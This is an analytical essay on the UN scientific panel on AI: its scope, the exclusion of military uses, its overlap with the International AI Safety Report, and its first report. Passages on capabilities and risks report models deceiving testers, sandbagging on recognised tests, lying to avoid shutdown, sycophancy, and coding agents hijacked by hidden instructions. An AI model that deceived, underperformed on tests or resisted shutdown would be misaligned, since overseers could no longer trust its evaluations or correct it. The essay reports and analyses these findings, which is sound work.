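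The remaining risks fall under three headings. Malicious use covers scams and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. The systemic risks that remain are those to the labour market and human autonomy. Other chapters deal with current capabilities, possible capabilities by 2030, and ways of managing risk.

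The 2026 report therefore covers more than catastrophic risks. It selects risks by whether they come from the newest capabilities, which is only loosely related to how much harm they could do. It includes a scam that costs a pensioner her savings but excludes serious pollution from data centres.

### The argument for dividing the work

Pouget and colleagues made the main case for two reports in August 2024, before states had agreed to create the Panel. They argued that no single body could meet every demand. Governments would take a report more seriously if it covered their concerns and they had helped to write it, but the wider scope and extra negotiation would slow it down. Scientists working without governments could move faster and go deeper, but their findings would have less political support.

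They therefore proposed two reports. One would be a broad UN report with close government involvement, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line and a full assessment typically takes five to seven years. Independent scientists would write the other report at least once a year, and it would cover only advanced AI. The scientists could include forecasts and scenarios, which governments might easily politicise if they helped draft the report.

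States did not carry out the UN half of this plan. The Panel consists of independent experts, reports every year and needs no government's approval for its text, so the argument that a UN report would be too slow and too political for frontier risk is now much weaker. Pouget and colleagues had warned against a purely technical, scientist-led process under the UN. They feared it would dilute the material on risk and still not gain the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

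Dilution is still a concern, because the Panel's 40 members have to consider farming, schools, jobs, culture and child safety as well as loss of control. The International AI Safety Report covers a much narrower subject with a writing team of more than 30, and over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Its secretariat includes staff from the British government's AI institute, which tests advanced models. It can also publish between editions, as it did in October 2025 with an update on capabilities and their implications for risk (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). The report is probably the better source for questions such as whether a particular test of biological knowledge is reliable.

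Leaving severe risk to this report would also let the Panel study subjects the report no longer covers. If both bodies spent 50 pages on cyberattacks and neither examined bias, governments would learn less than if the two had planned together.

### The case against leaving severe risk to another report

A government minister who reads only the UN's report could easily assume that a risk is minor because the report has no chapter on it. This matters most in countries without their own AI institute. Their governments may be unable to test an imported model and may not know that another report covers what the Panel left out. A few pages with clear references would largely solve this problem, but the Panel would have to understand the subject well enough to write them.

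Legitimacy is another concern. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the 2026 safety report, while 193 states can question the Panel's co-chairs in the General Assembly. China is on the published list of nominators, but the United States is not. Governments outside the process may find it easier to dismiss the report's findings as the worries of a small group of countries. Even within the process, Ireland's representative thought the general tone of the 2024 interim edition was "excessively negative", according to Pouget and colleagues.

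The safety report may also be less durable than the Panel. Pouget and colleagues thought it needed a permanent home and long-term funding, and considered the OECD, the International Science Council and the network of AI safety institutes as hosts. As of the 2026 edition, the British institute and Mila still shared the secretariat. The British government could stop supporting the report without asking the UN. The Panel's future isn't guaranteed either, since the General Assembly may reconsider its terms of reference in 2027, but that decision belongs to all member states.

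Separate reports can also leave related findings unconnected. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, a co-leader of the Geneva session on safe and trustworthy AI complained that scientific efforts on AI safety had been "largely moving in isolation". The damage from an AI-assisted epidemic, for example, depends both on what the system can help an attacker do and on whether a poor country has laboratories that can detect the disease. These subjects fall in different reports, so the Panel is better placed to consider both.

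Pouget and colleagues conceded that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable. They also advised the UN not to rely on the safety report as its only source on advanced AI, because some member states might feel excluded and reject the result. The Panel should follow this advice by covering severe risk in every annual report, drawing on the safety report for technical detail, and examining its claims as critically as those of any other source.

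Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the Panel, and two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the safety report. Pouget and colleagues considered shared experts a useful way to coordinate. But if the Panel and the safety report reach the same conclusion about loss of control, their judgements won't be fully independent. The Panel's other members can reduce this problem by checking the original studies themselves, especially where the safety report's conclusion rests on only a few of them.

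## The exclusion of military uses

States excluded military AI from the Panel's remit. In the preamble of resolution 79/325, they confined the Panel, the Dialogue and the resolution itself to "the non-military domain" and added that all three "do not refer to" AI "for military purposes", but they did not define either term.

### How the limit tightened

The United Nations Elements Paper of February 2025 sets no limit on the panel's assessment of military uses. Rev 2 has a mild limit, which the co-facilitators tightened twice over the next six weeks.

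| Text | Wording in the preamble | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Elements Paper, 28 February | None | Nothing |
| Rev 2, 4 June | The Compact sets out actions "to be undertaken in the non-military domain" | The Compact |
| Rev 3, 24 June | The resolution "focuses on" non-military AI and "does not touch" development or use for military purposes | The resolution |
| Rev 4, 17 July, and the adopted text | The resolution and "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" are "limited to" the non-military domain | The resolution, the Panel and the Dialogue |

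The limit may have entered the text before Rev 2, in the zero draft or Rev 1. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* and its later summary of Rev 1 mainly cover the two bodies' functions and structure, so they are weak evidence of what the preamble said.

The sentence in the United Nations text of Rev 2 describes the Global Digital Compact, not the Panel. One could argue that the Panel inherits the Compact's limits because it was created under the Compact, or that a description of the Compact doesn't restrict a body set up by another document. Global Partners Digital read the sentence as a restriction on the Panel and criticised it in June.

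In Rev 3 the co-facilitators applied the limit to the resolution itself. The verb "focuses" still allows some attention to military uses. "Does not touch" mostly rules that out, but a Panel member could have argued that the sentence limited the resolution, not what the Panel might study later. Rev 4 addressed this by naming the Panel's activities.

The public record doesn't show who asked for these changes. In their letter accompanying Rev 4, Chan Valverde (2025) and her co-facilitator said they hoped for delegations' support but didn't explain the changes. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* lists the military wording first among the additions in Rev 3, but gives no sponsor or reason for it. CADE treated paragraph 8, on the follow-up to the Dialogue, as the main substantive change in Rev 4, but the new wording about the Panel's activities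 mattered more for the Panel's scope.

The wording probably comes from resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. That resolution contains a clause "bearing in mind" that it "focuses on" military AI and "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". Rev 3 has almost the same clause, with the military and civilian domains swapped. Borrowing from the earlier resolution would explain why the limit is in the preamble, but not who wanted it.

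### What a limit in the preamble can do

"Bearing in mind" is a weak phrase by UN standards because it introduces a circumstance without ordering anything. The Assembly could have added a numbered paragraph that began "Decides that the Panel shall not assess military uses", but it didn't. Under paragraph 1(a) of the United Nations resolution, the Panel is to assess research on "artificial intelligence", a term the paragraph does not qualify. A bold Panel could argue that its task comes from the operative text and that a recital can't narrow it.

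This argument is weak. Lawyers commonly use a preamble to interpret the paragraphs that follow, and "artificial intelligence" is broad enough to need interpreting. Suppose a hospital board writes, "Bearing in mind that this review is limited to the children's ward, the board asks Dr Lee to report on infections." Readers would understand the request to cover every kind of infection, but only in the children's ward. The limit clarifies the request without contradicting it. The words "are limited to" are also unusually definite for a preamble, where the Assembly more often recalls, notes or recognises things.

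The resolution sets no penalty if the Panel writes about military drones, and a court seems unlikely to hear the case. But the Assembly appoints the Panel's members, questions its co-chairs up to twice a year and can reconsider its terms of reference in 2027. A government that joined the consensus could also complain that it had agreed only to a civilian panel. These pressures are probably enough to make the Panel's 40 scientists respect the exclusion, since they want governments to read their report.

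### What counts as military

States could have defined the exclusion in at least three ways. A user test would exclude whatever armed forces do with AI. A purpose test would exclude AI used to fight or to prepare for fighting, whoever uses it. A technology test would exclude systems designed for war, such as autonomous weapons, but not other systems that soldiers use. The table applies each test to six cases.

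| Case | User test | Purpose test | Technology test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that selects targets for an army | Outside the mandate | Outside | Outside |
| A civilian chatbot that an army uses to plan supplies | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| A state's cyberattack on a hospital | Depends on which agency attacks | Depends on why it attacks | Inside |
| A terrorist's use of AI to make a pathogen | Inside | Arguable | Inside |
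| Police surveillance | Usually inside | Inside | Inside |
| The effect of military demand on AI investment | Arguable | Arguable | Inside |

The purpose test fits the wording best, since the resolution refers to AI "for military purposes". "Domain" is vaguer, but it suggests a field of activity more than a set of employers. The technology test has the least support because the wording does not specify a type of system.

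Resolution 79/239 helps somewhat to show how far "military" extends. It covers AI applied in weapons and other means of warfare, and also in "systems that support military operations". On that reading, planning supplies for a brigade is military. The Assembly didn't say that the word means the same in both resolutions, but the two clauses mirror each other so closely that a different meaning would be odd.

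The purpose test excludes particular uses of AI, so the panel may still assess a model that also has military uses.

The target-selection system analyses drone video and ranks buildings for an army to bomb. The Panel can't assess how well it works, whether officers trust it too much or how many civilians die as a result. The Panel can still report published research showing that image-recognition software makes more mistakes in smoke and dust, because that also affects firefighters and self-driving cars. It can't apply the finding to the army's system, though an officer who reads it can.

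The chatbot is a more common case, because a company can sell the same model to schools, hospitals and an army. If published tests show that the model invents a fact in 3 of every 100 summaries, the Panel can report that figure. It describes the model itself, so it doesn't become military information when an army uses the model. The Panel should leave out how those errors affect the army's planning.

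An army hospital is a harder case. If a military doctor uses the chatbot to write up a soldier's broken leg, the user is military but the purpose is the same as in any other clinic. Under the purpose test, the Panel could use a study of such a hospital, though a cautious Panel would look for a study of a civilian hospital instead.

A state's cyberattack on a hospital is a hard case mainly because nobody may know who did it. The attacker could be a military unit, an intelligence agency or a criminal gang paid by a government. Investigators may need months to find out, and they may never agree. If the Panel had to identify the attacker before discussing the attack, it would need its own intelligence capability. It makes more sense to start from the victims, because the hospital and its patients are civilian. The Panel can cover how AI helped find the flaw in the hospital's software, which defences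 work and what harm followed, such as cancelled operations. It can leave out the attacking state's strategy.

A terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen isn't a soldier, and most people would call the attack a crime. The purpose test is less certain when a terrorist group holds territory and fights a war, because the group might use the disease against enemy troops. But in both situations the Panel would assess the same evidence about whether an AI system helps people with little training through the difficult steps. Making the exclusion depend on whom the group planned to infect would achieve little.

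Police surveillance is inside the mandate, but a user test would exclude some of it because some countries have police forces that belong to the armed forces. The Panel could study a facial-recognition camera run by civilian police in one country but not an identical camera run by military police in a neighbouring one. The purpose test would allow the Panel to study both, since both forces use the cameras to look for thieves. It would exclude the same camera if soldiers used it to find enemy fighters in an occupied city.

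Suppose, as a last case, that armies start buying a tenth of the world's AI chips, prices rise, and universities have to wait a year for theirs. If "do not refer to" were taken literally, the Panel would have to describe this civilian shortage without mentioning military demand as one of its causes, and its economic analysis would be flawed. Under a better reading, the Panel could count military purchases as part of total demand, as long as it didn't assess what the armies do with the chips.

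### The line in the preliminary report

Section 4.2 of the July 2026 United Nations preliminary report, "Scope of mandate", gives the Panel's own reading of the exclusion. The Panel said that the resolution "explicitly limits" its activities, and that it had therefore not addressed military applications of AI or lethal autonomous weapons. It also placed the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain". The Panel evidently doesn't take the ban on referring to military AI literally, since it had to mention the subject to exclude it.

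Section 4.2 mixes the three tests. "Military applications" follows the purpose test, but "lethal autonomous weapons" names a technology. These are commonly understood as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A police force could in principle use one against a gunman in a shopping centre, which wouldn't be a military purpose. The Panel may have had only armies in mind. If it meant to exclude the weapons in every setting, it went further than the resolution requires.

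Section 3.4, on security and the environment, states no military exclusion. The Panel covered AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and civilian systems without saying whether the attackers were criminals or governments, which comes close to defining the topic by who is attacked. One example is a 27-year-old flaw that an AI model found in the operating system OpenBSD, which could let a remote attacker crash a machine. Such a flaw is equally useful to a thief and a military cyber unit, so the Panel could describe it without specifying the attacker.

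The Panel was more careful about biology. Section 3.4 of the United Nations report refers to AI helping "private actors" with biological and other threats, and section 4.1 lists malicious use by "non-State actors" among the subjects on which the evidence is still poor. So in practice the Panel seems to have drawn the line for biology between states and everyone else. This is a kind of user test, and it leaves out state uses that would be hard to call military, such as a state's secret police using AI to design a poison for a dissident living abroad. Neither the resolution nor section 4.2 clearly excludes that case, and the Panel didn't discuss it.

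The Panel didn't take "non-military" to exclude state security in general. Its report described population-scale surveillance by governments as well as businesses, and noted that countries increasingly need computing power within their borders for reasons that include national security.

The Panel didn't address how much AI investment depends on defence budgets. The United Nations report includes a chart of capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, which rises from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to a projected $770 billion in 2026. The chart doesn't show how much of this spending serves military customers.

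### Why states might have kept military AI out

The drafts and covering letters give no reason for the exclusion, but two explanations are plausible. One is that the UN already had other places to discuss military AI. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes "a clear separation" at the UN between military AI and the problems of civilian AI.

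The older of the military talks concerns autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has worked on these since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms. The group's current mandate, which runs out in 2026, is to formulate by consensus the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding. Support is growing for banning autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and restricting the rest. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations, while others think existing law is enough. As of October 2026, the next major step is the treaty's review conference in November, where states will have to decide whether the group continues and with what task.

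The newer talks cover military AI other than these weapons, such as software for intelligence, logistics or advice on targets. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that resolution 79/239 led to a report by the Secretary-General on this wider field. He published the report in June 2025, while the Panel's mandate was still under negotiation, and recommended a dedicated process on military AI. The Assembly responded more modestly in December 2025, scheduling three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026, open to researchers, companies and campaigners as well as governments.

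The other plausible explanation is that consensus was easier without military AI. The Assembly adopted the Panel's mandate without a vote. Just over three months later it had to vote on both of its military AI resolutions, with the results that Bruun and colleagues report:

| Resolution of December 2025 | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/57, on lethal autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |
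| 80/58, on AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 |

The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against both, and Belarus against the first. These votes came after the Panel's mandate was complete, and the American position had changed since 2024, when the United States supported the resolution on autonomous weapons. So they don't show what negotiators expected in the summer of 2025. But the disputes were already old by then. After more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons, states still disagreed about whether to describe the weapons under discussion as "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word, but most others wanted to remove it, partly because keeping it might exclude weapons that only wound people or destroy property from the rules. A Panel with a military mandate would have faced arguments like this one from the start.

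### The objections

The most obvious objection to the exclusion is that the same technology serves civilian and military purposes. Civilian AI can threaten peace even if no army buys it, for instance by helping an armed group make a weapon, and Bruun and colleagues devote half of their survey to efforts to govern civilian AI. The separation is also weakening outside the UN. In October 2025 the European Commission included defence among the 11 sectors in its strategy for spreading the use of AI, along with plans for highly secured computing power. Bruun and colleagues call this a departure from the EU's usual practice of governing military and civilian AI separately. If public money for AI increasingly funds both uses at once, a panel that may assess only civilian uses will find it harder to say what the money achieves.

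The purpose test lets the Panel study a general-purpose model whatever armies do with it, which makes dual use a less serious objection to the exclusion than the lack of a UN body doing the same work for military AI. In the United Nations report, the Panel describes itself as the only standing UN mechanism for regular scientific assessment of AI. The talks on military AI are mostly diplomatic, though experts brief them. The Secretary-General's 2025 report summarized 49 submissions, 31 of them from states, and added his conclusions. It is a useful record of what governments think about military AI, but it contains no assessment of the research on whether they are right.

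The closest thing to a scientific body on military AI is probably the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which published a report in September 2025. But an international summit outside the UN created it to produce strategic guidance, and it doesn't have to report every year.

This gap particularly affects the evidence on severe risk. According to Bruun and colleagues, the dangers that states named to the Secretary-General included loss of human control, less time for decisions about targets, and wars that escalate because of a miscalculation. The Secretary-General also urged nuclear powers to agree that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. Anyone judging how likely AI is to contribute to a very large disaster would want these dangers assessed alongside AI-assisted epidemics and systems that resist shutdown, but the Panel can assess only the last two. Any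 overall judgement it published about catastrophic risk would have to leave out war.

Lifting the exclusion would be of limited help, because the Panel may use only existing research and armies keep much of theirs secret. A military chapter might consist largely of statements that evidence is missing, with governments disputing the rest. It might also make some states less willing to accept the Panel's findings on other subjects. On balance, the exclusion was probably a reasonable concession to get a body that every state could accept, but it would be easier to justify if the UN had an independent scientific assessment of military AI elsewhere.

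Diplomats in the military talks can use the Panel's technical findings. The resolution doesn't stop delegates in Geneva from citing its evidence that models behave differently when they detect a test, and asking what that means for software that advises on targets. But the findings apply to military systems only as far as those systems resemble the civilian ones that researchers have tested. A defence ministry may run a version of a model with some safeguards removed and secret training data added, and tests of the public version won't show how it behaves.

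## What the panel covered in its first report

The Panel could choose its own subjects outside the military field, so its preliminary report of 1 July 2026 is the best evidence of how it interprets its mandate. In it, the Panel promised a "balanced" analysis, which it defined as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This definition concerns how the Panel judges evidence and doesn't require equal space for benefits and dangers. If nine out of ten good trials of a tutoring program found that pupils learned less with it, a balanced report would be mostly negative about the program.

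The definition doesn't help the Panel choose subjects, however. The Panel said it had aimed to cover only "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, and it gave no test for what counts as pressing. Bengio partly explained the choice on 19 June, at the General Assembly's first session with the co-chairs. He said the members had picked the themes together, looking for those that mattered most to policymakers, according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), a machine-generated transcript.

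### A report written in under five months

The Assembly appointed the members on 12 February. They worked in seven groups, and every member could read each group's drafts and attend its meetings. In April they met in Madrid to settle the report's structure. Ressa said they had roughly a month to argue over the contents. Before publication, each member could refuse to endorse the report and have the disagreement stated at the end. Bengio said that nobody did, and that no single member could have vetoed the majority's view.

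Ressa told governments that because the members had to agree, the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The report may understate the members' concern on some subjects, but the need for agreement also removes hopeful claims. If a few members expected AI to cure several diseases within a decade and the rest doubted it, the panel would have left out that forecast.

The short schedule probably explains some careless figures. In the report's summary, the Panel credits automated laboratories with speeding up materials discovery more than tenfold. In the body, it says only that their data throughput rose tenfold, and a laboratory can produce ten times as much data without discovering ten times as many materials. The Panel also reports that monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose from between 20 and 30 to 423, and calls this a surge of 1,000 per cent, although its own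 numbers give at least 1,300 per cent. These errors don't change any main conclusion, but it is worth checking the summary against the body before quoting it.

### Seven domains, and the space for each subject

The seven domains are AI science and its likely course; applications in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security, systems and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, individual flourishing and child safety; and governance and reliability.

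The table regroups the report's subsections by main subject because these domains don't separate benefits from harms. It covers pages 14 to 44, where the Panel sets out its findings, and leaves out the summary, the introduction and the closing pages on gaps. Each subsection runs from its first page in the table of contents to the first page of the next one, and all its pages count toward one subject. Subsections 2.3 and 2.4 start on the same page and are counted together.

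| Main subject | Subsections | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms to people, rights and information | 2.7, 2.8, 3.5, 3.6 | 9 | 29% |
| Unequal access, concentration and the economy | 2.2, 2.3, 2.4, 3.3 | 6 | 19% |
| What AI systems can do and how to measure it | Opening of 2, 2.1, 3.1 | 6 | 19% |
| Severe risks, chiefly loss of control and cyberattack | 2.6, 3.4 | 4 | 13% |
| Opportunities | 2.5, 3.2 | 3 | 10% |
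| Governance | 3.7 | 3 | 10% |

The count is rough because most subsections fit more than one category. Subsection 3.4 includes pollution from data centres, and 2.6 includes faster science. Much of 2.1 is about AI systems that deceive their testers, and counting it under severe risks would raise that category to five pages. But present harms get the most pages on any reasonable sorting, which is some evidence against the fear that a panel co-chaired by Bengio would neglect them in favour of catastrophic risks. Supporters of development have more reason to complain, although the Panel also mentions benefits in passing throughout the report.

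The summary, by contrast, has a paragraph of about 145 words on severe risks and one of about 125 on present harms, so a minister who reads only the summary will think the Panel gave the two similar attention.

### Benefits that depend on what surrounds the tool

The Panel's clearest evidence of benefit concerns AI tools built for a single task. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease and has saved thousands from preventable blindness. The Panel partly credits an existing care network, since finding the disease helps little if the patient can't get treatment.

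The Panel is more cautious about general-purpose chatbots, and describes a randomised experiment from 2025 that shows why. The experiment followed nearly a thousand secondary school students learning mathematics in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without AI, and those with a version that gave hints and guided them step by step did 127 per cent better. In a later assessment of what they had learned, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. The guided version reduced this damage.

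The report is mainly about general-purpose AI, but many of the best-documented benefits come from narrower systems. This may be one reason the report has few pages on opportunities.

The economic findings are less settled. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That is plausible, but the American figure covers only young workers, so part of the gap may come from differences in who was studied. Forecasts vary even more. Cautious economists expect AI to add under 1 per cent to productivity over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation output rises about tenfold and real wages fall sharply.

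### Who has the computers

According to the United Nations report, the United States held 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China held 15 per cent, and all other countries shared the remaining 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91 per cent of all these models. The Panel also notes that a single supplier has at least 80 per cent of the world market at several steps in making AI chips.

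The 75 per cent figure excludes smaller clusters and any that their owners keep secret, but in a chart caption the Panel treats it as America's share of all AI computing.

The Panel argues that access to a finished product is not enough, because a country that rents a foreign model may be unable to inspect it, adapt it to local needs or stop the supplier withdrawing it. The problem is clearest in language, since developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The same model could therefore pose very different dangers in a Boston hospital and a clinic in Tigray.

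Most of the evidence comes from the places that have most of the computers. Economists have mostly studied rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, and the Panel warns that policies based on this research may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

### Children, companions and elections

The Panel reports an estimate that 1.2 million children across 11 countries in the Global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, which finds child abuse material online, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of abuse in 2025. The two figures can't be compared directly because the first is an estimate of victims and the second is a count of files.

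At least 24 per cent of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship. The Panel accepts that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term, about as much as talking to a person does. But it cites studies that found harmful responses in 9 per cent of interactions, and court cases in which families allege that a chatbot's failure to respond properly to suicidal thoughts led to a death. The Panel traces sycophancy, its term for chatbots agreeing too readily, to people's preference for answers that agree with them. Training a chatbot on users' preferences can therefore easily teach it to flatter them.

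Persuasion is another worry. In one study, extra training made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and careful prompting added as much as another 27 per cent. False claims were as persuasive as true ones. The Panel also reports that researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. It is cautious about the effects of such cases, noting, for example, that the social media platform's role is still in dispute in Romania, where the constitutional court annulled a presidential election over digital interference.

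### Capabilities and severe risks

Negotiators removed the word "capabilities" from the Panel's mandate, but in the introduction to the United Nations report, the Panel describes that mandate as the regular assessment of the "state, risks and capabilities of AI". Its findings begin with test scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to around 95 per cent. On Humanity's Last Exam, which its makers designed to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months.

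In its summary, the Panel connects these scores to risk, warning that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The warning gives no probability, and the Panel doesn't say how many people a catastrophe might kill or discuss human extinction.

Much of the concern is about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The Panel describes three problems that make each other worse. Models can systematically mislead people about what they know, plan or can do. They can also tell tests from real use, which the Panel calls evaluation awareness. The methods for controlling very autonomous systems are also unreliable. Suppose a laboratory asks a model 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus. If the model recognises the test and deliberately gets 80 wrong, the laboratory may wrongly conclude that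 it is safe to release.

The evidence for this is uneven. The Panel cites a 2024 survey article for its statement that models have lied and cheated to avoid shutdown, though newer models and studies existed by 2026. Its evidence on cyberattacks is more recent. The best success rate on CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known flaws in real software, rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year. Attackers have also got coding agents to run harmful commands by hiding instructions in material the agents read. This worked in up to 84 per cent of attempts, though the typical rate was lower.

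The Panel also discusses AI that helps to build AI. It reports that agents beat human researchers at engineering tasks of up to two hours but do less well on eight-hour tasks. It calls these results a lower bound because models have improved since. It then describes a long-term future of self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration", but gives no sources, dates or probabilities for it. This is probably the weakest passage in the report, and it is hard to reconcile with the promise to avoid undue bias in either direction.

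### The evidence dilemma

The Panel treats the evidence dilemma, in which evidence may arrive too late to inform a decision, as a central problem for governments. Suppose a company releases a companion chatbot in January and ten million teenagers are using it by June. To learn whether it makes teenagers lonelier, researchers must follow a group of users for perhaps a year, then spend some months publishing the results. By then the company has replaced the model twice, so the study describes a discontinued product. Waiting for the study would leave the teenagers unprotected for two years, but banning the chatbot in June might take away something that helped them.

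The Panel says that the companies building the newest models also design most of the safety tests and largely decide which results governments see. Older tests also stop being useful, once models score almost perfectly or if the answers were in their training data. The Panel lists remedies such as changing test environments, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. It concludes that the dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable".

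Bengio told the Assembly in June that governments would have to make some decisions without strong evidence. They might guard against a risk that never appears, or ignore one that turns out to be real. He suggested that they consider the stakes, as in ordinary risk management. A town may build a wall against a flood that has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, because the damage would be so great. The Panel leaves it to governments to decide how much to spend on such protection.

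Near the end of the report, the Panel gives examples of questions it can't yet answer with confidence. They cover productivity, jobs, chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors, environmental costs, the AI supply chain, whether governance measures work, and the effects of AI on culture and society. The examples don't include control over autonomous AI, which Bengio named in June as among the most important questions science has not answered. The Panel calls it unsolved elsewhere in the report, so the omission may only reflect how the members divided the work.

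### Where the panel came close to giving advice

Bengio told governments that the Panel doesn't make recommendations, because doing so would quickly politicise it. Most of the report follows this rule, but a few sentences do recommend policies. On harmful chatbots, the Panel wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". It could instead have reported whether chatbots cause less harm where companies are legally liable for that harm. On disinformation, the Panel also ranked one policy above the others, calling a move from policing individual pieces of content to regulating the systems that spread them "the most urgent governance shift required".

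Other passages comply with the rule even though they favour one side of a debate. The Panel said that banning all generative AI for minors would conflict with its useful applications in education and health care. A government can accept that and still decide that a ban would do more good than harm.

The Panel called a UN platform for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", and described the existing venues as partial and ad hoc. That may be right, but because the UN set up the Panel, the Panel should have shown more of how the platform compares with those venues.

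The co-chairs sometimes went further than the report. Ressa told the Assembly that making policy was its job, but according to the transcript she also said "we recommend". In the press release that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) issued on 1 July, she said that the risks to societies, security and "our species" were "too high", a value judgement that the report doesn't make. The UN's publicity also goes further than the report. *AI explained*, from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, describes the Panel's role as scientific but has the subtitle "Why the world needs to act now". A government that wants a narrower mandate in 2027 could quote all of these statements.

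### What states asked for in 2026

The Assembly's June session took place 12 days before publication, too late for governments to change much in the report. What they asked for there is still useful for judging how well the report met their expectations.

| Who asked | Request on 19 June | What the Panel produced |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China | Concrete recommendations on access to technology, finance and technology transfer | Evidence on unequal access, but no plan |
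| India | Equal attention to benefits, and strict adherence to the mandate | About a tenth of the findings pages mainly on benefits |
| Morocco | What AI does for development, and a report that names the "AI gap" | A section on the AI divide |
| European Union | Nine thematic briefs, including on children, the environment and misuse by non-state actors | Plans for briefs on children and the environment |
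| United Kingdom | How AI spreads through economies, without duplicating the International AI Safety Report | A page on adoption, and frequent citation of the safety report |
| United Arab Emirates | Disability, humanitarian work, energy and water | A box on food emergencies and short passages on energy and water, but very little on disability |

Developing countries disagreed about whether the report should make recommendations, according to the United Nations transcript. The Group of 77 asked whether it would contain "concrete and actionable" ones, and China and the Philippines also wanted recommendations. India, a member of the group, endorsed the group's statement but warned the Panel against "policy prescription" in its own speech.

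Some of the sharpest questions about severe risk also came from outside the West. Algeria cited experts' warnings about systems becoming too powerful and too autonomous. Russia wanted the Panel to put the interests of the "global majority" first, but also asked how people could keep control of AI that improves itself. Bengio replied that leading companies plan to build systems that design their own successors, and that science can't yet ensure control over the goals such systems would pursue. France told the Panel not to be afraid to sound the alarm, South Korea wanted governance to be "evidence-driven rather than fear-driven", and the United States did not speak.

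The Panel promised to take account of the outcomes of the Geneva Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, and said it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Any new task would still have to fit the mandate, unless the Assembly changed it, and the Panel would need to keep control of its conclusions to remain independent.

### Critics and other readers

Readers took different messages from the report. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the technology is closing* (2026) presented it as a call for quick action. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* emphasised that countries won't share the benefits fairly without investment and cooperation. Both messages are in the report, which covers so much that readers can usually find support for their existing concerns.

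The harshest criticism came from the Manushya Foundation, a human rights organisation. It thinks the Panel duplicates the work of two existing UN agencies, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, and that the report's neutrality protects the companies that own AI. In its view, the Panel documents a huge concentration of wealth and then offers training, literacy and access as solutions. The foundation also objects to using countries as the unit of comparison, arguing that workers in Manila and London who lose their jobs to the same model have more in common with each other than with the shareholders of the company that made it. It wants the Panel's central finding to be about ownership and the business model of large technology companies.

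The foundation exaggerates when it claims that the Panel avoids the subject of ownership. The Panel gives the private sector's share of new models, says that private firms make the decisions about safeguards and release, and asks who "owns the stack", meaning the chips, data centres and models. But it leaves open who will gain from AI, and it could say more about companies' motives without prescribing anything. For example, if researchers found that chatbots that earn money from time spent talking flatter users more than chatbots that charge a flat fee, the Panel could report that profit was a likely cause. The Panel can't adopt the foundation's demand that the UN constrain these companies, because that demand is political.

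A week after publication, Tucker and colleagues made a different complaint, that the Panel had not settled how it understands, secures or demonstrates its independence. The problem is real, because at least one member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer. "Independent" therefore can't mean that no member works for the industry. Ressa had told the Assembly in June that members disclose their interests on a continuing basis and that the Panel strictly limits who can attend its meetings or see its documents. These rules are sensible, but outsiders have to be able to check that members and the Panel follow them.

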